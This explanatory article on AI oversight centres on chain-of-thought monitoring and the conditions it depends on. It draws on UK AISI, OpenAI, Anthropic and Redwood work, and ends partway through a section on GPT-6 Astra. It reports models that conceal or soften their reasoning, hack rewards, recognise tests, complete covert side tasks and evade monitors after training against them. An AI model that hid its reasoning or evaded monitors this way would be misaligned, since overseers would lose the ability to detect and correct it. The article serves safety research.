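# AI alignment methods that depend on trends that may not continue

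## What it means for a safety method to depend on a trend

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government research organisation, wrote in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot promise their systems will always behave as intended, and that recent incidents show they sometimes do not. Much practical work therefore goes into oversight, which means detecting unwanted behaviour or properties in an AI system by testing it before release, monitoring it in use, or investigating afterwards.

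Many oversight methods depend on features of today's AI that nobody put there for safety. For example, models write out much of their reasoning in language people can read. Running a second model to check the first is affordable. Some developers publish capable models, so outsiders can download them and study their internals. Any of these features could change for reasons of cost or performance, and a method that relied on it would then weaken or stop working, however well designed it was.

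### How a language model computes

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, chunks about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. Its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted in training, store what it has learned and stay fixed during ordinary use. The weights are arranged in layers, stages of arithmetic applied to the input in sequence. A forward pass is one trip through all the layers, from the text so far to a prediction of the next token. The numbers computed along the way are the model's activations, which differ with every input.

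Inference means running a trained model. The model makes a forward pass, writes one token, adds it to the text and repeats. Training usually has two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a large body of text, and the training software adjusts the weights after each prediction to make the correct token more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. Often the grader checks only the result, such as whether a piece of code runs, so the reasoning that leads to it can take whatever form helps.

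That reasoning mostly appears as a chain of thought (CoT), the text a model writes for itself while working towards an answer or action. A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of computation it can do in sequence in a single forward pass. If it needs more steps, it can write down an intermediate result, read it back on the next pass and continue, much as a person does when multiplying large numbers on paper. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) calls this the necessity to think out loud and gives it as a main reason why the text is worth reading.

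### Enabling trends and ordinary weaknesses

An enabling trend is a continuing development in how AI is built, priced or released that a safety method needs but does not control.

Parents once relied on itemised phone bills in this way to find out whom a teenager was calling. The phone company listed the calls because it charged for each one, and the list happened to be useful to parents. When conversations moved to messaging apps, which run over a data connection, the bill still arrived every month but listed fewer and fewer calls.

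The phone bill always had weaknesses. It listed numbers and durations but not what anyone said, and it never showed calls from a friend's house. A parent could know about these gaps and allow for them, and they would be much the same next year. The move to apps was a different kind of problem because it took calls off the bill, and reading the bill more carefully could not recover them.

In chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring, a person or a second model reads a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour and steps in when the text contains a worrying intention. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo) explains that this works because models, like people, need to work through hard problems in steps.

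The ordinary weakness of chain-of-thought monitoring is that a chain of thought does not represent everything behind a model's answer. Korbak and colleagues accept this but argue that monitoring can still be a valuable extra layer of safety. Researchers can measure this gap and design around it. The method depends on a trend because it works only if models keep writing their reasoning down. If they stopped, monitorability could be lost. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, its outputs and other available evidence.

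Developers have some control over the conditions a safety method depends on, because they choose their models' architecture and training. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) slightly overstates the problem when it describes monitorability as depending on architectural and training properties "no one quite controls". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, wrote in a January 2026 brief that future development choices could easily destroy the usefulness of CoT monitoring. If so, other choices could preserve it. But the people making those choices mostly want speed, low cost and capability, and the people who run the monitor have to work with the resulting model.

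Readable reasoning in AI models has been a piece of luck so far, and nobody had planned for it. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak recalled that ten years earlier researchers expected capable agents to come from black-box networks reasoning in "high dimensional vector spaces". Overseers could have watched only the behaviour of such agents.

### Four questions to ask of a method

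How exposed a method is to its enabling trend comes down to four questions:

1. What must be true for the method to work?
2. What is pushing on that condition?
3. Would failure be gradual or sudden, and visible or silent?
4. What is the fallback?

A safety method can depend on a condition so ordinary that nobody writes it down. When a government institute tests a model before release and reports the results, it assumes that the model will stay the same afterwards. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* considers what happens if models keep learning while in use, and describes two scenarios that require neither an attacker nor any malice in the system. In one, training for helpfulness gradually makes a model agree to more requests, until the results of an earlier test of what it refuses are no longer accurate. In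 the other, the model learns to recognize signs of a test, such as formal wording and systematic probing, and behaves more cautiously when they appear.

Pressure on a condition that a safety method depends on tends to come from people with other goals. When reinforcement learning rewards only correct results, nothing in the training signal favours readable reasoning, and *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* warns that more of this training may push the text away from language people can follow. Well-meant safety work can add to the pressure. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) points to developers who penalise particular content in the chain of thought. A model trained this way may learn to leave its bad intentions out of the text and still act on them.

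Some failures are easy to notice, such as when a company stops publishing its models' weights and everyone who studied them knows within days. If reasoning text moves a little further from plain English with each release, the change is slower, but anyone who looks can still see it. The dangerous failures are those in which the method keeps giving reassuring results. If the chain of thought no longer drives what the model does, the supervisor is "reading a story while the actual computation runs elsewhere", as *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* puts it. The monitor still runs and raises few alarms, which looks like good news. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* makes the related point that developers do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight needs, so some of the loss could go unnoticed.

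A fallback is useful only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first method. If two monitors both read the model's chain of thought, neither is a good fallback for the other, because both fail if the model stops writing one. A monitor that checks the model's actions would still work, though it might catch less.

### The "Loss of Oversight" inventory

*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (UK AISI, May 2026), has the most complete list of these dependencies. They interviewed 25 experts from leading AI developers, government, non-governmental organisations and universities, reviewed the research literature and added their own analysis. For each source of evidence about a model, they asked which properties current oversight relies on, how those properties could degrade, and what technical means exist to preserve them.

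This scheme divides what an overseer can examine into four oversight surfaces: internal activations, the chain of thought, external actions, and communication between AI agents. Researchers read activations with tools such as probes, which are small classifiers trained to detect a property from a model's activations. These tools depend on the model's internal representations corresponding to something a person can interpret. Monitoring the chain of thought requires the reasoning to be in text. External actions are what the system does to the world outside it, such as running a command or sending a message. Watching them works best when a harmful act is plainly incriminating, and less well when a reviewer couldn't tell sabotage from an honest mistake. People can follow communication between agents today because agents pass text to one another.

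The report's chapters divide the subject differently, into five sources of signal: model behaviour, chain-of-thought reasoning, internal activations and circuits, memory architectures, and honesty training. The two divisions only partly overlap. Honesty training, for example, is an attempt to make models more forthcoming rather than a place to look, and it would change what an overseer finds on several surfaces. All five are technical features of the systems. The price of running a monitor and the public release of weights are also enabling trends, but they depend on markets and company policy.

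Taylor and colleagues count more than twenty degradation pathways, or ways a property that oversight relies on could erode. Some have already begun. For example, models are increasingly able to recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, which already threatens the validity of some alignment audits. Others are still hypothetical, such as a switch to architectures that reason in hidden internal states, which would severely weaken current monitoring.

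Taylor, the lead author, explained the ratings in a summary on the forum LessWrong. Severity is rated extremely high, high, medium or low. A pathway rated "extremely high" would substantially compromise its oversight channel and leave no clear fallback. Likelihood follows the PHIA yardstick, a scale from British intelligence analysis that ties words to ranges of probability. "Likely" means a 55 to 75% chance that the pathway reaches its listed severity before AI research and development is fully automated. So a pathway rated "likely" and "high" has a 55 to 75% chance of seriously damaging one channel, which is much less serious than the same chance of oversight collapsing as a whole. Because the deadline is an event and not a date, the same rating describes a risk over very different periods for a reader who expects full automation in two years and one who expects it in twenty.

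The overall conclusion is firmer than any single rating, which can be reasonable. Suppose three pathways threaten one channel and each has a 55% chance of coming true. If they are independent, the chance that at least one comes true is 1 − 0.45³, or about 91%. If they share a single cause, so that either all come true or none do, the chance stays at 55%. Real pathways lie somewhere between, since a cause such as more reinforcement learning could plausibly contribute to several of them. Twenty pathways therefore support the general warning, but less strongly than twenty independent ones would.

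Taylor and colleagues warn that current oversight depends on properties of AI systems that could easily have been otherwise, and that many of these properties are likely to erode unless someone intervenes. The pressures they name are larger training runs, more capable models, more autonomous use in more complicated settings, and new ways of building AI systems. The possible replacements are at different stages of development. Developers have begun to use simple probes in some products, while more advanced methods of reading a model's internals remain experimental. Most training for honesty is at an early stage.

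Taylor, speaking personally and not for the Institute, describes oversight today as "Not great, not terrible". When models deliberately do something bad, overseers can usually catch them, sometimes because the model admits it. Auditors can also usually find a hidden goal if the model itself can detect it by introspection. Problems the model is unaware of, such as an isolated backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour), are much harder to find. Taylor regards the general growth of AI capabilities as the dominant problem and the specific pathways as more acute and perhaps more preventable. The distinction is useful here because rising capability makes almost every method harder to apply, while the reversal of an enabling trend can make a particular method stop working.

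### Where the experts disagree

The interviewees disagreed about whether latent reasoning, in which a model carries out multiple steps of reasoning in its internal numbers instead of in text, will replace written reasoning. If it does, one of the strongest current sources of oversight will disappear, so any estimate of how long chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring will stay useful depends on a forecast about engineering.

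One argument that models will keep reasoning in text is that recurrent models, which feed their internal state back into themselves, cost more to train. In pretraining, a standard model can learn from every token of a passage in parallel because the whole passage already exists, while a recurrent model has to finish each step before starting the next. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a single-author post written separately from the Institute's interviews, suggests that this barrier may weaken. Later training usually scores whole outputs instead of single tokens, so recurrent models face no similar handicap there, and developers who spend more of their computing on that stage may find the extra cost of pretraining easier to accept. The post also counts a double-digit number of papers on recurrent language models within a year. This count is weaker evidence than the argument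 about cost, because it shows interest in the design but not whether a leading developer will pay for it at full scale.

Another dispute is whether safeguards on a model's actions are enough to prevent harm. Control protocols monitor those actions and can block a suspicious one, roll it back, or have the model produce its output again. If these safeguards are enough, a developer could lose the chain of thought and still run its systems with some confidence. Otherwise, the developer needs strong evidence before release that the model itself is aligned. People who trust action monitoring therefore tend to worry less about latent reasoning.

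Much of the evidence about a model before release comes from honeypots, which are controlled scenarios that give the model an opportunity to misbehave. The experts also disagreed about how meaningful this evidence is. If a model recognises the bait and behaves well, that is little evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. They disagreed too about whether training a model to be honest or transparent carries over to real use, since a model might learn to look honest only in training. Another disagreement was over how far models will develop concepts that no human has, and how much that would matter. A model's activations will be harder to label as its concepts become less like human ones.

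### How far interviews can go as evidence

Interviews are a good way to collect mechanisms. Someone who trains models for a living may know of a pressure that has not appeared in the literature, and 25 such people will together miss fewer pressures than a single team would. Their disagreements are also useful because they show where a measurement would change somebody's mind.

Interviews are much weaker as a source of probabilities. The likelihood and severity ratings are the judgements of Taylor and colleagues, not a tally of the experts' votes, and some of the experts may not support the recommendations. The experts also work in a small field. They read many of the same papers and study many of the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 25 independent observations would be. Some work for the companies whose practices are in question, and others are paid to research oversight.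 This doesn't make them wrong, but it is a reason to want quantitative evidence.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit, cites UK AISI's warning about architectures in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, which sets out a way to estimate how many steps in a row a model can compute without writing anything down. Companies could publish this estimate, which would make part of the debate over latent reasoning measurable. Since May, UK AISI has also used its tests of unreleased models to track the properties that monitorability depends on. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

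## Monitoring written reasoning and the conditions that made it work

Many of the researchers who promoted chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring in 2025 also published an unusually frank list of the ways it could fail. Some of the conditions it depends on concern how models compute, and others concern what developers reward in training.

### What a monitor does

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that fixes bugs in its software. The agent reads a bug report, writes out its reasoning and proposes an edit. Before the edit takes effect, the company's system sends the bug report, the reasoning and the edit to a monitor. The monitor is usually a second, less capable language model instructed to look for signs of misbehaviour. It returns a verdict or a suspicion score. If the score is high enough, the system can block the edit, substitute a safer action or send the transcript for closer review. *Chain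 of Thought Monitorability* points out that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful where a second attempt takes little time or computation, because the system can discard the suspicious attempt and have the agent try again.

A weak monitor can oversee a stronger agent partly because the agent's reasoning is often blunt. Korbak and colleagues quote lines such as "Let's hack", "Let's sabotage" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". The last line is typical of a prompt injection attack, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent will read. A reviewer who saw only the transfer would have to guess the reason.

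The design of today's models helps explain why such lines appear. A single forward pass allows only a limited number of sequential steps, so any long enough chain of dependent steps has to go through the text. This limit doesn't guarantee that people can read the text, since a model could in principle use words as a private code. Models mostly use words in their ordinary senses because they learned them from human writing in pretraining.

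Training also affects what written reasoning reveals. When people prompted older chatbots to "think step by step", training had pushed the resulting text to look helpful and harmless, like any other output. Reasoning models learn to write a chain of thought before answering, and their reinforcement learning normally scores only the answer, so the reasoning can contain things that training would penalise in a reply. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study that planted hints in questions for open-weight reasoning models, found that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning texts and 0.0% of its answers. These figures are rough because they came from keyword matching, but a monitor that read only the answers would have missed nearly all of these acknowledgements.

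### Two reasons to trust the text

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two reasons to expect useful evidence in a chain of thought. One is necessity, where the model cannot do the task without writing intermediate steps. The other is propensity, where the model tends to write its thoughts down even when it doesn't need to.

Monitoring written reasoning is more reliable when a model needs to write out its reasoning than when it only tends to, because a model that needs to can't stop without losing the ability to do the task. A tendency can disappear while the model stays just as capable, for instance after training that penalises long reasoning. It is unclear how much of the method's early success came from need and how much from tendency. It is also unclear whether the worst harms always require hard reasoning. Sabotage that has to avoid detection probably does, but as people give AI systems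 more authority, a single simple action could do serious damage.

### The first evidence, and what happened under penalties

OpenAI published the founding study in March 2025. Baker and colleagues looked at reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. They prompted a less capable model to read the model's written reasoning, and this caught misbehaviour more effectively than monitoring actions alone.

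Researchers also tried adding the monitor's verdict to the training reward. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) reports that this improved task performance and suppressed some of the unwanted behaviour. But it could also teach a model to keep misbehaving while leaving its plans out of the text. A model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it, and only the second also earns the extra reward that cheating brings.

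A second study from 2025, by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, found that models left information out of their chain of thought even though nobody had deliberately trained them to. In tests of this type, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer A. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful chain of thought should include it. The models often used the hint but left it out of their chain of thought.

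The measured rate of disclosure depends heavily on the test. *Lie to Me* cites Chen and colleagues' faithfulness score of 39% for the model DeepSeek R1, but measured 74.8% for the same model using different questions, hints and scoring. Its two scoring methods also gave different overall scores, 69.7% and 82.6%. These studies establish that omissions are common, but they don't provide a figure stable enough to use in a risk estimate.

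Researchers also disagree about what an omission means. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's computation is spread across many parallel parts, so any explanation in words must leave things out. A missing hint may show that the explanation is incomplete without showing that it is false. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, suggested in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the practical test is whether the text contains enough information for developers to monitor the model. METR treats the chain of thought as the model's scratchpad for memory and planning, which can omit a hint such as a professor's remark and still contain the steps of a cyberattack.

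### Does monitoring fail only on easy tasks?

Emmons and colleagues tested this idea in 2025 by making the hints harder to use. Copying a hinted answer takes almost no thought, so a model has no need to write about it. They used GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, to compare simple hints with hints that require a calculation. One of the harder hints gives the correct answer as (X + D) mod 4, with the letters numbered from A = 0, so X is 23 and D is 3. Their sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hinted answer is C.

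Google's Gemini models often took the hinted answer without saying so when the hint was simple. When the hint was complex, they chose the hinted answer about as rarely as they did with no hint, and they worked through the hint openly when they did use it.

Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families. Dhoot tested each model on 60 questions it could usually answer correctly without help, so that a wrong answer was less likely to be just a guess. Dhoot then measured how often the model followed a hint and concealed it, minus how often it chose the hinted answer when given no hint. For simple hints, this difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, the largest difference for any model was 5 points.

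The result supports the necessity argument, but it doesn't show why a model ignores a complex hint. Dhoot notes that the model might be unable to decode the hint, or might be less inclined to cheat when the hint makes it reason. Models that rarely follow complex hints also provide few examples of how openly they behave when they do.

A further experiment directly measured how much a model needed written reasoning to decode a hint, by comparing its accuracy with a chain of thought to its accuracy when it had to answer at once. A puzzle that one model could not solve without writing could be easy for another. Most of the models needed text to multiply large numbers, for example, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Even when models could decode the hint without writing, they concealed their use of it in no more than 30% of cases. That is encouraging, but it is evidence of a tendency to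 disclose the hint, which training against a monitor could remove.

### A two-part safety case

Schulz turns the distinction into a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One part shows that the model cannot carry out some dangerous task, such as copying itself off the company's servers, without its chain of thought. The other shows that if the model did use its chain of thought for that task, a monitor would catch it. The chain of thought can be an incomplete or dishonest account of how the model reached an answer, as long as the model cannot hide the dangerous reasoning from the monitor.

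The first part is hard to test. If researchers only remove the reasoning section, the model may reason in its reply instead, and the test will overestimate what it can do without a chain of thought. Models also benefit from meaningless filler text, because each extra token gives them another forward pass in which to compute, so a test without filler can underestimate this ability. The test can also underestimate it because the model might deliberately underperform.

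For the second part, researchers need to know whether the model could hide its reasoning if it tried. Emmons and colleagues gave models progressively more help: a description of the monitor, specific hiding strategies, private space for planning, automated searches for better tactics, and finally reinforcement learning against the monitor. Specific strategies had some success, automated searches had more, and with enough reinforcement learning the models evaded the monitor completely. Schulz argues that a model in public use should pass every version of the test that relies on prompts alone, because it may well come across text explaining how to hide its reasoning, including research papers on the subject.

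Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) makes a limited argument of this kind about Claude Mythos Preview. The company has little confidence that any leading model gives a complete account of its reasoning, but it believes that if a topic does not appear legibly in the text, the model is probably not doing sophisticated step-by-step reasoning about it. In one test, Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning with a paraphrase, and the model did no worse on mathematics problems. This suggests that, at least in mathematics, the model did not rely on a code hidden in the exact wording. Anthropic has no broad tests of which dangerous tasks the model can do without extended reasoning, and it acknowledges that subtle underperformance may not require much reasoning.

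### What the 2025 position paper called fragile

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* appeared in July 2025 with 41 authors, including staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. It called monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity" and described four developments that could end it.

The first danger is more reinforcement learning that rewards only correct results. In earlier experiments, language models drifted away from ordinary English under such rewards. A second danger is direct supervision, where developers reward the text itself for being short, inoffensive or in a certain style.

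Indirect pressure is harder to avoid. The same weights usually produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good can also change the reasoning. Developers can also create pressure by using the monitor as intended. If they repeatedly fix the problems it finds, the remaining problems will tend to be ones it doesn't detect. The fourth development is a switch to latent reasoning.

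Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. They did not ask for a permanent ban on supervising written reasoning, because some forms of supervision might make models reason more safely. They also made no recommendation on whether to show users the raw reasoning. Users could report problems, but a company embarrassed by what users saw might start training the reasoning to look safe.

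### OpenAI's attempt to measure it

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which introduced the paper "Monitoring Monitorability", supplied the first large set of tests in December. It has 13 evaluations across 24 environments, of three kinds:

- Intervention tests change something in the model's situation, such as adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can find out why the behaviour changed.
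- Process tests use problems with only a few valid solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests measure some fact about the result independently, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task, and check whether the monitor can predict it.

OpenAI's charts use a score called g-mean squared. In its basic form, this is sensitivity (or recall), the share of cheating that the monitor catches, multiplied by specificity, the share of honest work that it doesn't flag. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and leaves 80% of honest work unflagged scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero, because its specificity is zero.

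In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought worked much better than reading only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor. Results were generally good, but monitorability was very low on Scruples, a task that tests whether a monitor can spot reasoning about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user too readily.

OpenAI also checked whether reinforcement learning was already making written reasoning harder to monitor, a concern raised in the position paper. Over two of its large training runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little. This is reassuring about the amount of training used at the time, but two runs from one company don't show what would happen in a much larger run.

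Model size was a greater concern. A larger model does more computation per token, so more of its reasoning can take place in its activations and less has to appear in writing. OpenAI trained a family of models spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and compared them at equal levels of capability. A small model that reasoned at length could roughly match a large model that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. But the small model took more compute to run, or was slightly less capable. OpenAI calls this tradeoff a "monitorability tax". Its size is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized one did not fit the pattern well.

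Monitors also worked better when the model was asked follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" Most of the benefit came from the model's reasoning about the question rather than its reply to the user, much as the reasoning in *Lie to Me* disclosed more than the answers did. The results were preliminary, but the technique is attractive in practice because a company can use it after the model has acted, and only on cases that seem worth the extra cost.

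None of these tests fully shows how a monitor would perform against a real attempt at harm, because models may recognise the scenarios as tests and better-behaved models provide fewer examples of misbehaviour to detect. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) sets a demanding standard for real use: whenever a model succeeds at a harmful action that requires reasoning, the incriminating part of that reasoning must appear in a form the monitor can read.

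### Whether models can control their reasoning text

A model that needs its chain of thought might still learn to disguise it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported how well 13 models could change their reasoning text on request. The test suite, CoT-Control, has more than 13,000 tasks that combine problems from existing benchmarks with instructions about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words.

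The models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Telling them someone was monitoring their reasoning raised these rates only slightly. Automated searches for better prompts helped on the instructions used in the search, but the gains mostly didn't carry over to new kinds of instruction.

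Larger models had somewhat more control over their written reasoning, and models had less control when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning also reduced control. In one small open model, the controllability score fell more than tenfold during training. More reinforcement learning may therefore help monitoring by keeping control low, but it may also make models less likely to reason in ordinary English, which monitoring also depends on. OpenAI did not know why controllability was so low or whether it would stay low, and scores rose later in the year with GPT-6 Astra.

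Writing in lowercase is very different from concealing a plan, so the test is only a proxy. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared controllability with monitorability in 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the instruction and the kind of monitorability test, so a low controllability score cannot replace a direct measurement of monitorability. Anthropic tested concealment more directly by giving Mythos Preview a secret side task. When the model wrote long chains of thought, it completed the task undetected about 3.8% of the time, up from about 0% for earlier models.

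### Accidental grading at Anthropic and OpenAI

By 2026, both companies had reasons to keep reasoning text out of the training reward, and both found that they had included some. Anthropic disclosed in April that a technical error had given the reward code access to chains of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office work and a small set of science and engineering tasks. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning.

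Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier, separate error in Opus 4.6 that affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. Redwood suggests that someone could have found the later, larger error by inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward system. If 8% were faulty, the chance of seeing at least one would have been 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. For the smaller error, the chance would have been about 1%. An automated check could cover many more cases by altering the reasoning text and seeing whether the reward changes.

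The same post praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI then built a system to detect this kind of grading, ran it on past training and found that some of its own graders, the language models that score transcripts during training, had also received chains of thought. The released models affected included GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which the faulty grader had scored 1.5% of the training transcripts.

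OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably small. Letting graders see the chain of thought had no easily measurable effect on their scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its monitorability score, but it did not do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking. In separate experiments, it deliberately applied pressure to the chain of thought to see how much was needed to change it. All but one of these experiments used more affected samples than any released model had received.

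Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed. OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that news of the error had caused. The remaining concern is about effects too rare for the tests to detect. The faulty grader scored 1.5% of all transcripts. If the model mentioned a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of those, and the grader marked it down only then, this would affect 15 in every million transcripts. The average grade would barely move, and the general monitorability score might not change, but the model could still learn to stop mentioning the goal.

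Whether 15 in a million is enough to teach a model anything depends on the size of the training run, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. Redwood thinks even this fraction could plausibly be more training than almost any published study of the question has used. OpenAI's experiments are persuasive about the text features they tested, such as how confident the text sounds, but rare admissions of bad goals may respond differently. Staff at OpenAI told Redwood they considered the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons, so Redwood's favourable judgement rests partly on trusting the company. Redwood says in its review that the evidence would not convince a reader who suspected selective reporting.

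Even in that scenario, the monitor would probably catch the model planning a specific harmful act. But developers would lose early evidence that the model had bad goals, which they need when deciding whether to release it.

Accidental grading may not be the main pressure on written reasoning, either. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Claude models disclose less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models mainly because they do not sharply separate thinking from answering, so training on answers also affects the reasoning. Developers also train new models on transcripts from old ones, which can pass on a tendency to conceal reasoning. Better checks on the reward code would not address either problem. Accidental grading has also continued. Anthropic later estimated that reasoning had leaked into the reward in at least 2.7% of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to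 the investor site Webull, and set a target of less than 0.1%.

### The conditions CoT monitoring needs

1. The most capable AI systems continue to be reasoning models that work in language. Chatbots without extended reasoning led the field for only about two years, so this design could be replaced too.
2. Long reasoning has to pass through written tokens and cannot take place entirely in a model's activations.
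3. Dangerous tasks are too hard for the model without that writing. Researchers have to check this again for each new model.
4. The text remains in language that the monitor can understand.
5. Training does not teach the model to make its reasoning look good, whether through deliberate grading, software errors or spillover from training on answers.
6. The model cannot reliably disguise its reasoning, even when it knows about the monitor.
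7. The monitor is good enough to recognise a dangerous plan and cheap enough to run wherever one might appear.
8. Whoever runs the monitor can see the full reasoning. OpenAI's December 2025 comparison with other developers' models was limited to those that gave access to it.

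## GPT-6 Astra and the measured decline in monitorability

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The accompanying *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports OpenAI's safety tests of the model, describes a substantial fall in chain-of-thought (CoT) monitorability since the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can do more without writing out its reasoning, writes less when it does reason, and has more control over what it writes. Each of these changes weakens a condition that CoT monitoring needs.

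OpenAI released Astra anyway, because its tests showed Astra respecting security and safety restrictions more often than Sol. In one test, both models continued 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff in a simulation. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The lower count could reflect better behaviour or the monitor detecting less of the misbehaviour. Better behaviour probably explains much of the difference, because serious misbehaviour includes acts such as deleting cloud data without permission, which leave a trace whatever the model writes. The count is weaker evidence about dishonesty that would show only in the model's reasoning.

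### What each monitor could see

OpenAI compared three monitors, each with a different part of the record:

- The CoT-only monitor reads the task and Astra's reasoning.
- The action-only monitor reads the task, the commands Astra runs through its tools, their results and the final output.
- The full-context monitor reads all of this. OpenAI uses this kind in production and, with Astra, extended it to all outside use that involves tools.

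OpenAI used the tests from its December 2025 paper, *Monitoring monitorability*, with a few additions, to test ordinary conditions, in which nobody pushes the model to hide anything. GPT-5.6 Sol was the monitor. The CoT-only monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, and the full-context monitor generally did too. The action-only monitor did better on Astra.

Most of the decline for monitors that read only the chain of thought came from missing text. Astra often wrote short reasoning that omitted or softened the evidence the monitor needed, and it wrote no reasoning, or almost none, more often than Sol did. When OpenAI compared stretches of reasoning of equal length, the gap largely closed on several tests. But customers who run Astra at medium effort get much less reasoning than they would from Sol, and at that setting Astra scored lower on almost every test.

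Length does not explain all of the decline. Even when it was long, Astra's reasoning remained less informative on a test of destructive actions and on one that adds a patient's opinion to health questions. The added material shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning justified them on grounds that looked independent of that material. On a set of impossible coding tasks, Sol's reasoning tended to be explicit about bypassing a constraint, while Astra's tended to present a similar workaround as ordinary code cleanup. OpenAI does not treat Astra's wording as proof of deliberate concealment, but such wording is harder for a monitor to judge.

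Some of the improvement in action-only monitoring is real. On two tests, Astra's final answers more often acknowledged the information that had influenced them. On another test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better only because it hid them less well, which may not be true of a later model.

### Control over the written reasoning

In March, OpenAI found it reassuring that models rarely managed to change their reasoning text on request. By September, they succeeded much more often. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Longer reasoning is harder to control and Astra tends to write less, so a comparison that ignored length would have exaggerated the difference. The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and all eight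 types of instruction that OpenAI reported.

In one example, OpenAI asked three models to solve a physics problem while alternating capital and lowercase letters throughout their reasoning. GPT-5.5 used much of its reasoning to discuss whether to follow the instruction, and did not follow it. Sol wrote mostly symbols instead of words. Astra alternated the letters from the first word. All three models got the right answer.

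Astra was also instructed to think about anything except the question, which was to name the official known as the "masked man on the white horse". It described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. The question requires recall but little reasoning, so the example shows that Astra can do an easy task while writing about something unrelated, but not that it can conceal a long calculation.

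UK AISI ran its own controllability test before release and found a change in the same direction. Astra followed the constraint on 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. Control again fell sharply over longer reasoning. Outsiders usually see only summaries of the reasoning, and the Institute found that up to 80% of these were missing on long simulated hacking tasks.

### What Astra does when told of a monitor

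A model may be able to control its reasoning without using that ability against a monitor. OpenAI tested whether Astra would use it this way with a honeypot containing a target that Astra was not supposed to attack. Astra rarely attacked the target unprompted, so OpenAI instructed it to attack and measured how many of the successful attacks the monitor caught.

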